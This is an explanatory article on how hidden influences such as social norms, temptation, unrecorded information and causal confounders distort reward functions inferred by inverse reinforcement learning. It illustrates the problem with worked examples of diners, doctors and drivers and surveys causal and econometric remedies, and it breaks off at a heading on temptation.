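# Confounding in inverse reinforcement learning: separating human values from norms, temptation, drugs and other influences on behaviour

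## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person or animal is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns numerical scores, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and estimates the reward function. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the subject to machine learning. Economists had been estimating closely related models, called dynamic discrete choice models, since the 1980s.

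In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer records the behaviour of a person, the demonstrator, and infers a reward function from it. The method interests researchers who want machines to act on human values, because nobody knows how to write those values down but records of human behaviour are plentiful. "Values" here means what the demonstrator would endorse on reflection, whereas the inferred reward function is the score that best explains the recorded actions. The two coincide if only values drive the actions, but usually something else does too. People leave a tip because the waiter is looking, or eat a cake because it is in front of them. A hidden influence is any cause of action that the observer's model leaves out. The model has only the reward function to account for the effects of such causes, so the observer ends up counting the influence as reward.

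### States, actions and noisy choice

Economists and computer scientists both model the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, a transition probability p(s'|s,a) that the next state will be s', and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule, possibly probabilistic, that gives the demonstrator's action in each state.

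To choose well, the demonstrator has to weigh the immediate reward of an action together with where it leads. The sum of the two is the action's value:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s')

The sum runs over possible next states, and V(s') is the discounted total the demonstrator can expect from s' onward. A perfect optimiser always picks the action with the highest Q. In real data, however, people in the same recorded state do different things on different days, and a model of perfect optimisers gives such a record a probability of zero. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both literatures, calls this statistical degeneracy.

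The usual way out is softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality. An action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/σ)

σ sets how noisy the choices are. As it shrinks towards zero, the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. With two actions and σ equal to 1, an advantage of 1 in value makes the better action 73% likely, and an advantage of 2 makes it 88% likely. The logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their values divided by σ, so an observer who knows how often the demonstrator chooses each action can work out the difference in value between them.

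Ramachandran and Amir put the inference into Bayesian form in 2007. The observer starts with a prior, a distribution over reward functions that expresses what seemed plausible before any data came in. For each candidate r, softmax choice gives the probability of every recorded action, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood. The posterior is proportional to the two multiplied together:

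P(r | data) ∝ P(r) × Π π_r(a_t | s_t)

Other methods choose among rewards differently. Ng and Russell looked for a reward under which the observed policy scores much higher than the alternatives. Brian Ziebart and colleagues later used the principle of maximum causal entropy, which selects the policy that matches the recorded behaviour on average while assuming as little else as possible. This principle again yields the softmax formula, and Rawat and Rust describe the result as nearly isomorphic to the econometric models Rust built in the 1980s. The discussion of hidden influences below therefore applies to more than one algorithm.

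### Why the model leaves so much out

Inverse reinforcement learning's model of human action leaves out habit, pressure and error, which makes more sense given the two aims Ng and Russell had for it. The first was scientific. Reinforcement learning might serve as a model of how animals and people learn, and a scientist testing that idea needs to know which reward the animal or person is pursuing. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples, and cite Ng and Russell's introduction for its overview of such work. The second aim was to build an agent that could learn from an expert how to behave successfully in some domain.

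Driving shows why the second aim calls for a reward function. The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans* points out that a programmer writing the reward by hand would have to list every consideration a driver attends to and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Recorded driving already contains those trade-offs. One could also copy the driver's policy directly, but Ng and Russell held that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The right reward function would still apply when the road changes to one that the recorded policy does not cover.

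The simplification does little harm for these purposes. An expert pilot or driver is mostly doing the task, and an agent can perform the same task even if its reward function wrongly explains the expert's behaviour. Pieter Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that, when rewards are weighted sums of known features, an agent can do as well as the expert by matching the expert's average features, although this does not reveal the weights. Ng and Russell did list suboptimal demonstrators among the open problems. But learning what people value is a third, more demanding aim, because the reward function must explain the behaviour correctly. For example, it must capture why a diner tips as well as reproduce the tips.

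### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is difficult even without hidden influences. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Reward functions are not identifiable from behaviour in a single environment, even if the demonstrator pursues them faithfully. Ng and Russell call this "degeneracy" in the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and treat it as a key issue in every version of the problem.

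A reward that is the same everywhere, such as zero, fits any recorded behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. The units of reward are also ambiguous. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant to each leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every possible environment. Adding c at every step changes the total of every policy by c/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor, and rescaling preserves the ranking of totals. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial, much like a choice between dollars and cents.

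Their proofs concern perfect optimisers, and the results differ somewhat for a demonstrator who chooses by softmax. With a constant reward, such a demonstrator would choose at random, so any pattern in the record rules that reward out. Doubling every reward makes the demonstrator favour the better options more strongly, but doubling the noise σ as well restores the original choice probabilities. The data therefore determine only the ratio of reward to noise, and an observer has to fix one of them by assumption.

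A more serious ambiguity comes from what Ng and colleagues in 1999 called potential-based shaping. It adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s', where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. In the discounted sum along a path, each state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. Policies don't affect the starting state, so shaping changes all their returns by the same amount.

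Suppose a woman walks home from a street through a park, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 for the park and 0 elsewhere. Entering the park adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to her reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 5, which discounts to 4.5, so the two cancel. An observer of her walks therefore cannot distinguish a woman who enjoys entering parks and hates leaving them from one who has no feelings about parks. Either reward predicts her walks correctly while the park stays as it is. Then the city locks the gate, so that walking towards the park leaves her standing in the street. If the observer has attached the 4.5 to the action of walking to the park, the model now predicts that she will push at the locked gate forever, for a discounted total of 45, unless going home by another road gives her a higher total. Rawat and Rust state the general result that rewards which cannot be told apart in the environment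 where behaviour was recorded may imply different behaviour in a new one.

A perfect fit to behaviour proves little about what the demonstrator values. In an extreme member of this family, σ is 1 and the reward of each action is the logarithm of the frequency with which the demonstrator takes it. This reward function reproduces the recorded behaviour exactly but contains no other information. It treats whatever the demonstrator does often as what the demonstrator values.

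Observers can narrow the set of rewards that fit the behaviour by adding assumptions or data. Econometricians often assume that the reward of one action in each state, the anchor, is known and usually zero, and measure the other rewards against it. The number of unknown rewards then equals the number of free choice probabilities, and the inversion has one solution. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards that still fit the behaviour perfectly. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that watching one demonstrator in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identifies the reward up to a constant. Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. If the observer can choose any transitions, a small, logarithmic number of experiments recovers everything about the reward that any experiment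 could.

These results are strong, but they all assume that the demonstrator's choices in every environment come from the same reward and nothing else. If a waiter watches the diner in every restaurant the experimenter can devise, the experiments will precisely recover a reward function that includes the waiter's influence on the diner's choices.

### The missing causes

Each factor in the likelihood is the probability of an action given only a state and a reward function. This assumes that, given the reward and the environment, everything else about the demonstrator's circumstances affects the action only as noise.

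*Data for IRL*, a LessWrong post from a summer research programme of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, objects that in the standard formulation "the chosen action only depends on the reward it would bring" and on the world around the demonstrator, while real conduct has other sources. The post names social norms (shared rules that people follow partly because others expect it or punish breaches), temptation (as when an addict takes a drug against his better judgement) and manipulation (which in the post includes social influence and drugs that alter what a person wants). It calls such factors "essentially confounding variables" and argues that an observer can draw causal conclusions about values only after accounting for them.

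Mistaken beliefs have a similar effect. In another example from the post, a person takes a longer route because she does not know of a shortcut, and an observer who assumes she knows about it infers that something along the longer route attracts her. The post also reports a small experiment in which an agent had to fetch a key from one corner of a grid before it could open a chest in another. The data did not include whether the agent was carrying the key. An early algorithm, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assigned reward along the path to the key. The later causal-entropy version did much better on this grid. The author adds that this version does not solve the general problem of missing features. That seems right, because many influences on people, unlike the key, leave no regular pattern in the order of their actions.

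The post proposes using either a more flexible model of decision-making, with enough data to train it, or a model that borrows structure from psychology, such as the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. It also recommends recording people in many contexts, since someone who acts on a value in one setting but not in another may have been following a norm. The recordings should also be long enough to capture any manipulation as it happens. The author presents all this as uncertain and describes the claims about what data is needed to learn human values as armchair reasoning.

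The planner is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, with whatever biases it has. If an observer using the flexible model lets the planner vary freely, almost any reward fits any behaviour with a suitable planner, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that a preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem. The psychological model avoids it by restricting the planner in advance, but that model may be misspecified, meaning that it differs from how the demonstrator really chooses. A commenter on *Data for IRL* argued that if a slightly wrong model of human planning already leads to a badly wrong reward function, the approach has a serious problem, because a crude approximation is all that anyone is likely to have. The same commenter thought the dependence of values on context was a minor obstacle compared with people's poor planning and limited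 knowledge.

### What Rust's shocks can absorb

Econometricians allowed for incomplete records. In John Rust's 1987 model, the demonstrator sees more than the observer does. The full state is a pair (s, ε), where s is in the record and ε is a list of private shocks, one for each action, that raise or lower that action's reward at the time of the choice. The reward for action a is r(s,a) + ε(a). The demonstrator always takes the best action given both s and ε, and its choices look random to the observer only because the observer can't see ε. If the shocks follow the bell-like type 1 extreme value distribution, with a mean of zero and the same spread for every action, the choice probabilities that the observer sees match the softmax formula exactly.

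So the formula has a reading on which hidden causes of action are perfectly welcome. The restrictions on them do the work. Rust requires the joint transition to split into two factors:

p(s', ε' | s, ε, a) = g(ε' | s') × p(s' | s, a)

The second factor contains no ε, so today's private shock can affect the next recorded state only through the demonstrator's action. The first factor contains neither ε nor s, so tomorrow's shock is independent of today's, given the new recorded state. This factorisation is the conditional independence assumption. A passing whim satisfies it, but a bad back, a jealous husband or a habit violates it because each lasts from one day to the next. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say it is made for computational convenience. Methods that allow lasting shocks exist, but they need considerably more computation.

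A confounder in the strict causal sense is an unrecorded common cause of the action and of the state or outcome, and it invalidates the second factor. Imagine a bar where the manager is on the floor half the time. When he is there, 90% of customers tip on the first round and 90% get quick service for the rest of the evening. When he is away, both figures are 20%. Tipping has no effect on service in either case. The manager's presence is not recorded, and the data show quick service for 77% of those who tipped and 28% of those who did not. An observer who reads this difference as an effect of tipping has the wrong transition probabilities before inferring anything about reward. If quick service is worth 4 units to the customer, the observer will conclude that each tip gains the customer about 2 units.

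*Data for IRL* uses "confounder" more loosely, as much writing on value learning does, for any hidden influence that an observer mistakes for value. A norm that makes people tip but has no effect on what happens afterwards is a confounder only in this looser sense. The distinction matters in practice because an observer can remove the strict kind of confounding by learning the true transition probabilities, for example by assigning tips at random and watching the service. That experiment would not stop the observer from mistaking the norm's influence for value.

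### The diner and the audience

A small calculation shows how the looser kind works. A diner is deciding whether to tip. Leaving nothing has a reward of 0, and tipping has a reward of −1 because, on reflection, this diner would rather keep the money. When somebody is watching, which happens on 80% of visits, pressure from the norm adds 3 to the reward of tipping. Let σ be 1, and suppose the tip has no later consequences, so that the difference in value between the two actions equals the difference in reward.

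| Visits | Net reward of tipping | Probability of a tip | Reward the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an audience | +2 | 0.881 | +2 |
| Alone | −1 | 0.269 | −1 |
| All visits pooled | varies | 0.758 | +1.14 |

An observer whose record leaves out the audience has only the last row. The odds of a tip are 0.758 to 0.242, and their logarithm is 1.14, so the observer concludes that the diner likes tipping, when in fact the diner dislikes it. More data of the same kind makes the observer more confident in this wrong answer. Suppose the observer starts out thinking rewards of +1 and −1 equally likely. Each tip multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by e, about 2.7, and each visit without a tip divides them by the same amount. After ten visits with eight tips, the odds in favour of +1 are e⁶, or roughly 400 to 1. After a hundred visits they are far higher.

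The shocks in Rust's model would not have absorbed this influence, because they must average zero and the audience adds 2.4 on average. This shift moves the estimate in one direction, and a large enough shift reverses its sign. The conditional independence assumption still holds if the audience's presence is random on each visit, independent of earlier visits, and changes nothing afterwards.

A hidden influence can also shrink an estimate. The diner's average reward for tipping is −1 + 2.4 = 1.4, but the observer infers 1.14. The estimate is 0.26 too low because the audience varies. The softmax curve flattens towards its ends, so a mix of very willing and unwilling visits produces a tip rate closer to one half than a steady reward of 1.4 would. Shrinkage is easiest to see when the influence averages to zero. Suppose a second diner gives tipping a reward of 2, and her mood adds 3 on half her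 visits and subtracts 3 on the others. She tips 63% of the time, so the observer infers a reward of 0.54, which is too low but has the right sign. Shrinkage is often tolerable because it resembles a higher σ and preserves the order of preferences as long as moods vary equally in all the situations being compared.

An unrecorded influence is worst for anyone who wants to use the result when it is correlated with something in the record. Suppose the first diner's record shows whether each visit was at lunch or in the evening. Three quarters of the visits are in the evening, when somebody watches 90% of the time. At lunch somebody watches 50% of the time, so the overall share is still 80%. The diner tips on 82% of evening visits and 57% of lunch visits, and the inferred rewards are 1.51 and 0.30. The observer concludes that the diner cares much more about tipping in the evening, but the difference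 arises only because the diner is watched more often then. The model fits the record very well, but its predictions fail once the time of day is no longer linked to being watched. If screens were put around the evening tables, the model would still predict a tip on 82% of evening visits, while the diner would leave one on 27%.

The obvious remedy is to record whether the diner has an audience. The observer can then estimate the first two rows of the table separately, finding +2 with an audience and −1 without, so an audience adds 3. *Data for IRL* recommends this comparison across contexts, and it helps a lot. However, treating −1 as the diner's own valuation assumes that the norm exerts no pressure when the diner is alone, and people still feel norms when nobody is there. A diner who values tipping at −2 and feels a pressure of 1 when alone and 4 in company would tip on the same visits,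 and by the same amounts, as one who values it at −1 and feels a pressure of 0 when alone and 3 in company. The observer could not distinguish them by recording more visits.

The zero for leaving no tip is an anchor of the same kind. Being seen may make tipping pleasant, which adds 3 to tipping, or make not tipping shameful, which subtracts 3 from not tipping. The tip rates are identical in both cases because only the difference between the actions enters the softmax formula. The first diner would welcome company and the second would want to avoid it, so a record of which tables they ask for could distinguish them, if nothing else influenced where they sat. The record would not show whether the diner would, on reflection, keep the wish to look generous. If so, part of the 3 belongs with the diner's values, and an observer who subtracts all of it wrongly removes that part.

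## Doctors and drivers who know more than the record shows

Many demonstrators act on facts that also affect the outcome. A doctor examines the patient before prescribing and a driver watches the brake lights ahead, but the observer's data often omit the examination and the lights. The omitted facts are confounders in the strict causal sense, like the manager's presence in the bar. An audience that changes whether a diner tips need not be a confounder in this sense, because it may not affect anything that happens afterwards.

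*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple medical example. Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. Doctors check each patient's blood pressure and always prescribe accordingly, but the dataset records only the treatments. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would therefore infer that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes. With softmax choice and σ equal to 1, the inferred reward for B is higher than that for A by ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 for every patient. A machine that maximised this reward would prescribe B to everybody, including the patients who need A.

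The mistake gets worse if the observer also looks at outcomes. Suppose each treatment cures 90% of the patients it suits and 30% of the others. Every patient gets the suitable treatment, so the observer sees 90% recovery under both A and B. The observer concludes that the treatments work equally well and that the doctors must favour B for some other reason, perhaps because it is cheaper or easier to give. In fact the doctors care only about recovery, and the observer has learned nothing about how much it matters to them.

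A randomised trial would correct part of this. It would show that B cures 75% of patients when given to everybody, and that A cures 45%. The observer could then explain the doctors' choices by recovery alone, since a difference of 30 percentage points accounts for the 1.10 if a recovery is worth about 3.7 units. The observer would no longer infer a taste for B that the doctors don't have, but 3.7 is still too low. A doctor who valued recovery at 3.7 and knew the blood pressure would choose between a 90% and a 30% chance of a cure and, under softmax choice, would pick the wrong treatment for one patient in ten, whereas the real doctors never do. Their private knowledge still looks like noise to the observer and shrinks the estimate, as the second diner's moods did.

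### The no-unmeasured-confounder condition

The doctors' data violate a condition that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call "no unmeasured confounder". First, any variable in the model that directly influences an action must appear in the history of states and actions available to the learner. Second, anything else that influences the action must be independent of the background causes of every other variable. A doctor who tossed a coin between treatments would satisfy the second part, because the toss is unrelated to the patient's health. Unrecorded blood pressure violates the second part. It also affects recovery directly, so it is not one of the private shocks that Rust's independence condition allows.

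When the condition holds, seeing an action and imposing it come to the same thing. For a single decision,

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x)

The left side is the probability of outcome y if somebody forces action x, and the right side is the frequency of y among the recorded cases of x. An observer needs the left side to know what the demonstrator was choosing between, but a dataset of unforced behaviour contains only the right side.

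An observer cannot tell from such a dataset whether the two sides are equal. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any Markov decision process with possible hidden confounders, there is another that produces the same recorded transitions and average rewards but behaves differently when somebody intervenes. The observer therefore has to know something about how people made the decisions, or run an experiment.

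In their driving example, a drone films a motorway, and a learner uses the footage to work out how to follow the car in front. That car is slowing down (U = 1) half the time. The human driver sees its tail light, which the footage doesn't show, and accelerates (X = 1) only when the car in front is not slowing. The distance between the cars is good (Y = 1) if the driver accelerates behind a car that is not slowing or holds back behind one that is, and otherwise bad (Y = 0). The driver's reward is αY, where α is a positive number that the learner isn't given. The driver always keeps a good distance and so gets a reward of α every time.

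A learner could copy the driver's frequencies, a method called behavioural cloning. The driver accelerates half the time, so the clone does the same at random and earns 0.5α on average. Inverse reinforcement learning does no better. In the footage, the distance is good whether the driver accelerates or holds back, so the learner estimates that either action guarantees a good distance and that every policy performs as well as the driver's. But a policy of always accelerating earns only 0.5α, because the car in front is slowing down half the time.

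The estimate of the driver's reward fails too. Since both actions appear to lead to the same distance, the model predicts that the driver will accelerate half the time, whatever the value of α. The data would fit a driver who wanted a bad distance as well as one who wanted a good distance. An observer who reads the footage this way therefore finds no evidence that the driver cares about distance, even though it governs everything the driver does.

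An experiment would at least expose the problem. If a test car accelerated or held back without regard to the tail light, each action would produce a good distance half the time. No policy that ignores the light can do better, but the human driver keeps a good distance every time. The observer could then infer that the driver knows something missing from the footage, but not what it is.

### When a learner can still imitate

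A learner can sometimes match a demonstrator despite hidden causes. In 2020, Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim published a criterion for when this is possible, and in 2021 Kumor and colleagues extended it to sequences of actions. The learner needs a causal diagram, which contains no numbers. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects and marks where hidden common causes may lie.

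The criterion concerns back-door paths, which are chains of arrows that link an action to the outcome and start with an arrow pointing into the action. In the medical example, blood pressure influences both treatment and recovery, which gives the path treatment ← blood pressure → recovery. An open back-door path makes the action and the outcome vary together for reasons other than the action's effect. A learner can usually block a path by taking account of a recorded variable in the middle of it. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point into. A collider blocks the path unless the learner takes account of it. For example, burnt toast and an electrical fault may be unrelated, but once a smoke alarm has gone off, ruling out the toast makes the fault more likely.

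To apply the criterion, the learner chooses which recorded variables to use as inputs for each action, then checks the actions from last to first. At each step, it redraws the diagram as if its own rules already governed all later actions. The action passes if, in the redrawn diagram, it has no influence on the outcome or its inputs block every back-door path from it to the outcome. If every action passes, the learner can match the demonstrator's average reward by taking each action as often as the demonstrator did given the same inputs, whatever the probabilities behind the diagram. Bareinboim and colleagues add that the criterion is also necessary if each action's available inputs include everything that comes before it. In that case, if the criterion fails, any behavioural clone falls short of the demonstrator in some environment that fits the diagram.

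The learner in the opening example can't match the doctors, because no recorded variable lies between blood pressure and treatment. Suppose instead that a nurse turns the blood pressure into a risk score, the doctor prescribes from the score alone, and the hospital records the score. The path is now treatment ← score ← blood pressure → recovery. A learner that uses the score blocks this path, so it can match the doctor without seeing the blood pressure.

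A learner can sometimes copy an early action badly without affecting the outcome. Suppose a driver picks a lane for reasons nobody recorded, then chooses an exit based on a road sign that appears in the data. If only the exit affects where the driver ends up, and the learner also chooses it based on the sign, picking the wrong lane won't change the destination.

Recording more variables is not always enough. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a driver who hears other cars' horns. The horns and the wind both affect the speed and position of the surrounding traffic, but the drone records only the traffic, not the horns or the wind. In the paper's numerical version, the right action depends only on the horn, and the driver always chooses it and scores 1.

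Leaving the traffic out of the learner's inputs keeps the path action ← horn → traffic → outcome open. Including it blocks that path but opens another, action ← horn → traffic ← wind → outcome, on which the traffic is a collider. No choice of inputs blocks both paths, and standard inverse reinforcement learning yields a policy that scores 0.5.

These examples were designed to be extreme. Bareinboim and colleagues also drew 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams and measured the gap between the clones' average outcome and the demonstrator's. Where imitation was possible, clones whose inputs met the criterion had an average gap of about 0.05%, which the researchers attribute to sampling error. Clones that used all the recorded variables, or only the recorded direct causes of each action, had gaps of up to 0.27%. That is tiny compared with the driving example, where half of the reward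 was lost. In most of the random models, hidden causes probably had only a modest effect on both action and outcome. Doctors and drivers are a harder case because they seek out the facts that matter most to the outcome.

### Matching performance without learning the reward

A behavioural clone does only as well as the person it copies. Ruan and colleagues extend the causal criterion to inverse reinforcement learning so that a learner can also improve on a mediocre demonstrator. They set up a game between the learner, who chooses a policy π, and an imaginary opponent, who chooses a reward r from a family known to contain the true one. The opponent tries to make the demonstrator look as good as possible compared with the learner:

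min over π, max over r: (demonstrator's average reward under r) − (π's average reward under r)

If the learner brings this gap to zero, its policy does at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward in the family, including the true one. A negative gap means the policy does better under all of them.

To play the game, the learner must calculate how much reward a new policy would earn, using data in which nobody followed that policy. Hidden confounders make this calculation go wrong in the driving example. Ruan and colleagues prove that the calculation is valid for policies whose inputs pass the criterion and form a minimal set, one where dropping any input would make the criterion fail. If a policy has unnecessary inputs, the data may not determine how much reward it would earn. Once the learner has a minimal set, it can solve the game with existing algorithms.

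The improvement can be large, though the demonstrations may contribute little to it. In one example without hidden causes, a driver accelerates at random and scores 0.5, while the learner finds a policy that scores 1. The learner is given the form of the reward, αx + βz − γxz, where x is the action, z is the state of the traffic, and α lies between 0 and γ. Every reward of this form favours accelerating when z is 0 and holding back when z is 1. The learner could therefore have found the best policy without the demonstrations, and it never identifies the correct α, β and γ because the best policy doesn't depend on them.

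Matching a demonstrator's performance is therefore a weaker goal than recovering the reward. A clone that uses the nurse's risk score can match the doctors without estimating what they want, so it provides no basis for deciding who should get a third treatment if the hospital acquires one. In the game, the opponent's reward is a worst case for the learner and need not resemble the driver's actual aims.

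Knowing the reward also does not guarantee good performance. A machine that knew exactly how much the driver cared about distance, but could not see the tail light, would still keep a good distance only half the time. A learner may therefore fail to match a driver because it cannot see what the driver sees, even if it has the driver's values right.

### The smallest change that makes the doctors look right

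Benac and colleagues ask how much information must be missing from an existing dataset if the demonstrators were acting almost optimally. They do not try to reconstruct the missing information. This resembles a sensitivity analysis in statistics, which calculates how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn a result. Their method, minimum-perturbation inverse reinforcement learning, has two phases.

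In the first phase, the observer fits one reward function r(x,a) to all the trajectories, where x is the recorded part of the state. A trajectory is one continuous run of behaviour, such as one patient's stay in hospital. This phase is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In the medical example, it gives B a reward 1.10 higher than A's.

In the second, the observer freezes this shared reward and gives each trajectory n its own adjustment:

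r_n(x,a) = r(x,a) + Σ κ(x,μ_k) z_n(k,a)

The points μ_k are spread over the recorded states. The function κ equals 1 at μ_k and decreases with distance from it. Each coefficient z_n(k,a) raises or lowers the reward of action a near μ_k, in trajectory n only. The observer looks for coefficients that make the recorded actions likely, with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. For a patient who received A, the adjustment must favour A by more than 1.10 before A becomes the better choice.

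Several constraints make the size of the adjustments meaningful. Freezing the shared reward prevents the observer from improving the fit by changing everybody's reward. A further penalty keeps the predictions for an unadjusted trajectory close to those of the first phase, so any improvement must come from the coefficients. A coefficient of 1 always adds 1 to the reward at its own point; otherwise, the observer could make the coefficients arbitrarily small by scaling up their effect. The noise level also stays fixed, because it determines how large an adjustment a given choice requires.

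Benac and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated navigation task, where they knew what information the observer lacked. An agent moves up to a central square and then turns left or right according to a fact hidden from the observer, who sees only the agent's position. The shared reward predicts 99.9% of actions outside the square but only 67.9% inside it. The adjustments raise accuracy inside the square to 99.6%. They also used a simulator of chemotherapy for a brain tumour and records from 1,684 intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure, whose clinicians could give a drug that raises blood pressure, fluid through a drip, both, or neither.

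| Task and data available to the observer | Accuracy with shared reward | Accuracy with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one choice | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two choices set by one hidden fact | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two choices set by two hidden facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy, all variables but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
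| Chemotherapy, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation figures measure accuracy in the regions where the hidden facts matter. The best evidence for the method is the size of the adjustment in those experiments. It more than doubles when there is a second hidden fact, but doesn't grow when the same hidden fact settles a second choice. Similarly, in the intensive-care results, removing all the clinical variables raises the size of the adjustment from 5.63 to 13.66, while adding variables that barely predict treatment hardly changes it. The size of the adjustment seems to depend on the information that matters to the decisions rather than the number of variables in the data.

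The accuracies with adjustments are weaker evidence, because the observer fits each adjustment to the same trajectory it then explains. The intensive-care model has 30 points and four actions, which gives 120 coefficients for each stay, while an average stay contains only about 60 decisions. The penalty pushes many coefficients towards zero, but high accuracy is still unsurprising with so many of them, and it does not show that the model would predict a new patient's treatment.

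The assumption that the demonstrators are experts who rarely make mistakes is a more serious problem. Suppose B is better for all patients, and the quarter who received A were treated by exhausted doctors who prescribed the drug they had learned first. The treatment data could be identical to those in the opening example. The method would then produce the same adjustments, and the observer would attribute a real error to missing information. Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors, but they acknowledge that the same data support either reading and that the choice depends on whether one trusts the doctors or the data collection.

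The penalty applies once per trajectory, so a single coefficient can account for the same deviation at many points in a patient's stay. Explaining a mistake that a doctor makes every hour therefore incurs a smaller penalty per decision than explaining a single slip. This is a problem because persistent mistakes look the most like preferences. Separating lapses from good reasons requires some account of how people err, such as a model of temptation.

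Even if the doctors are always right, the method doesn't change the shared reward found in the first phase, which still puts B ahead for everybody. It does give the observer a warning about the dataset. A large adjustment is a reason to collect better data or use algorithms designed for hidden confounding, while a small one supports more confidence in ordinary methods.

### What repeated observations reveal

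Observing the same person or patient several times can separate a lasting hidden cause from random error without assuming that anyone is an expert. Suppose low blood pressure is chronic and each patient receives treatment three times. If doctors always prescribe by blood pressure, 25% of patients get A all three times, 75% get B all three times, and nobody gets a mixture. If doctors instead make independent mistakes a quarter of the time, only 1.6% of patients get A all three times and 42% get B all three times. The overall share of A is 25% in both cases, so an observer who pools the visits cannot tell the two cases apart.

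Econometricians have worked out when this kind of reasoning identifies hidden types, which are groups of people who choose differently for unrecorded reasons. Hiroyuki Kasahara and Katsumi Shimotsu studied this in 2009 for a finite number of permanent types. In their simplest case, the recorded circumstances change over time in the same way for every type. Three periods of data are then enough to identify each type's share of the population and its choice probabilities, as long as the recorded circumstances take at least as many values as there are types and changes in them affect the types' choices in sufficiently different ways. If past choices also influence present ones, six periods are enough, provided that the same rules apply in every period and only the preceding period matters directly.

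Blood pressure usually changes over time, so permanent types may be too restrictive. Yingyao Hu and Matthew Shum showed in 2012 that an observer can also identify the behaviour of a hidden state that changes. Four periods are enough if the rules stay constant, and five if they do not. Their main conditions are:

- The recorded and hidden variables together form a Markov process.
- Last period's hidden state affects what is recorded now only through last period's record and the present hidden state.
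- The recorded data respond to the hidden state strongly enough that different distributions of it leave different traces.
- Some further assumption, such as an ordering, fixes which hidden state is which.

Once economists have the choice probabilities for each hidden state, they can estimate rewards by the usual methods, but they still need the usual anchor.

A learner that has to act can also mistake its own actions for evidence. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, consider drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice, although the ice is invisible on the road. A self-driving car trained on their behaviour learns that fast driving goes with dry roads. It may then treat its own speed as evidence that there is no ice. This inference is wrong because the car, unlike the drivers, chose its speed without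 knowing the forecast.

Their numerical example has five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A clone that learns from whole sequences starts by pulling a lever at random, which has a 20% chance of being the best. It then treats this pull as if an informed demonstrator had made it, and raises that probability to 60% before seeing any result. Even if the lever pays nothing, the clone still puts the probability at 33%, instead of the correct 8%. As a result, it tends to repeat its first guess.

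The remedy is to learn about the hidden fact only from what happens after each pull, not from the pull itself. Vuorio and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone can identify the policy that does this if the hidden fact stays fixed throughout each demonstration and every combination of state and action keeps recurring. The proof requires infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length. Their practical algorithm relaxes these requirements by letting the learner explore the environment.

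None of these results establishes what a hidden type is. The patients who received A three times may have had low blood pressure, or their doctor may prescribe A out of habit. In the medical example, recovery rates would show which explanation is right. If doctors assigned A by habit, without regard to blood pressure, 45% of the patients on A and 75% of those on B would recover, or 67.5% overall. Informed doctors achieve 90%, while the best anybody could do without knowing the blood pressure is 75%, so a recovery rate above 75% is evidence that the doctors know it. This test works because everyone agrees that the doctors are trying to cure their patients. An observer who is still trying to find out what a person wants can't use it, because they don't yet know what would count as success.

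## The doughnut shop: temptation modelled as impatience

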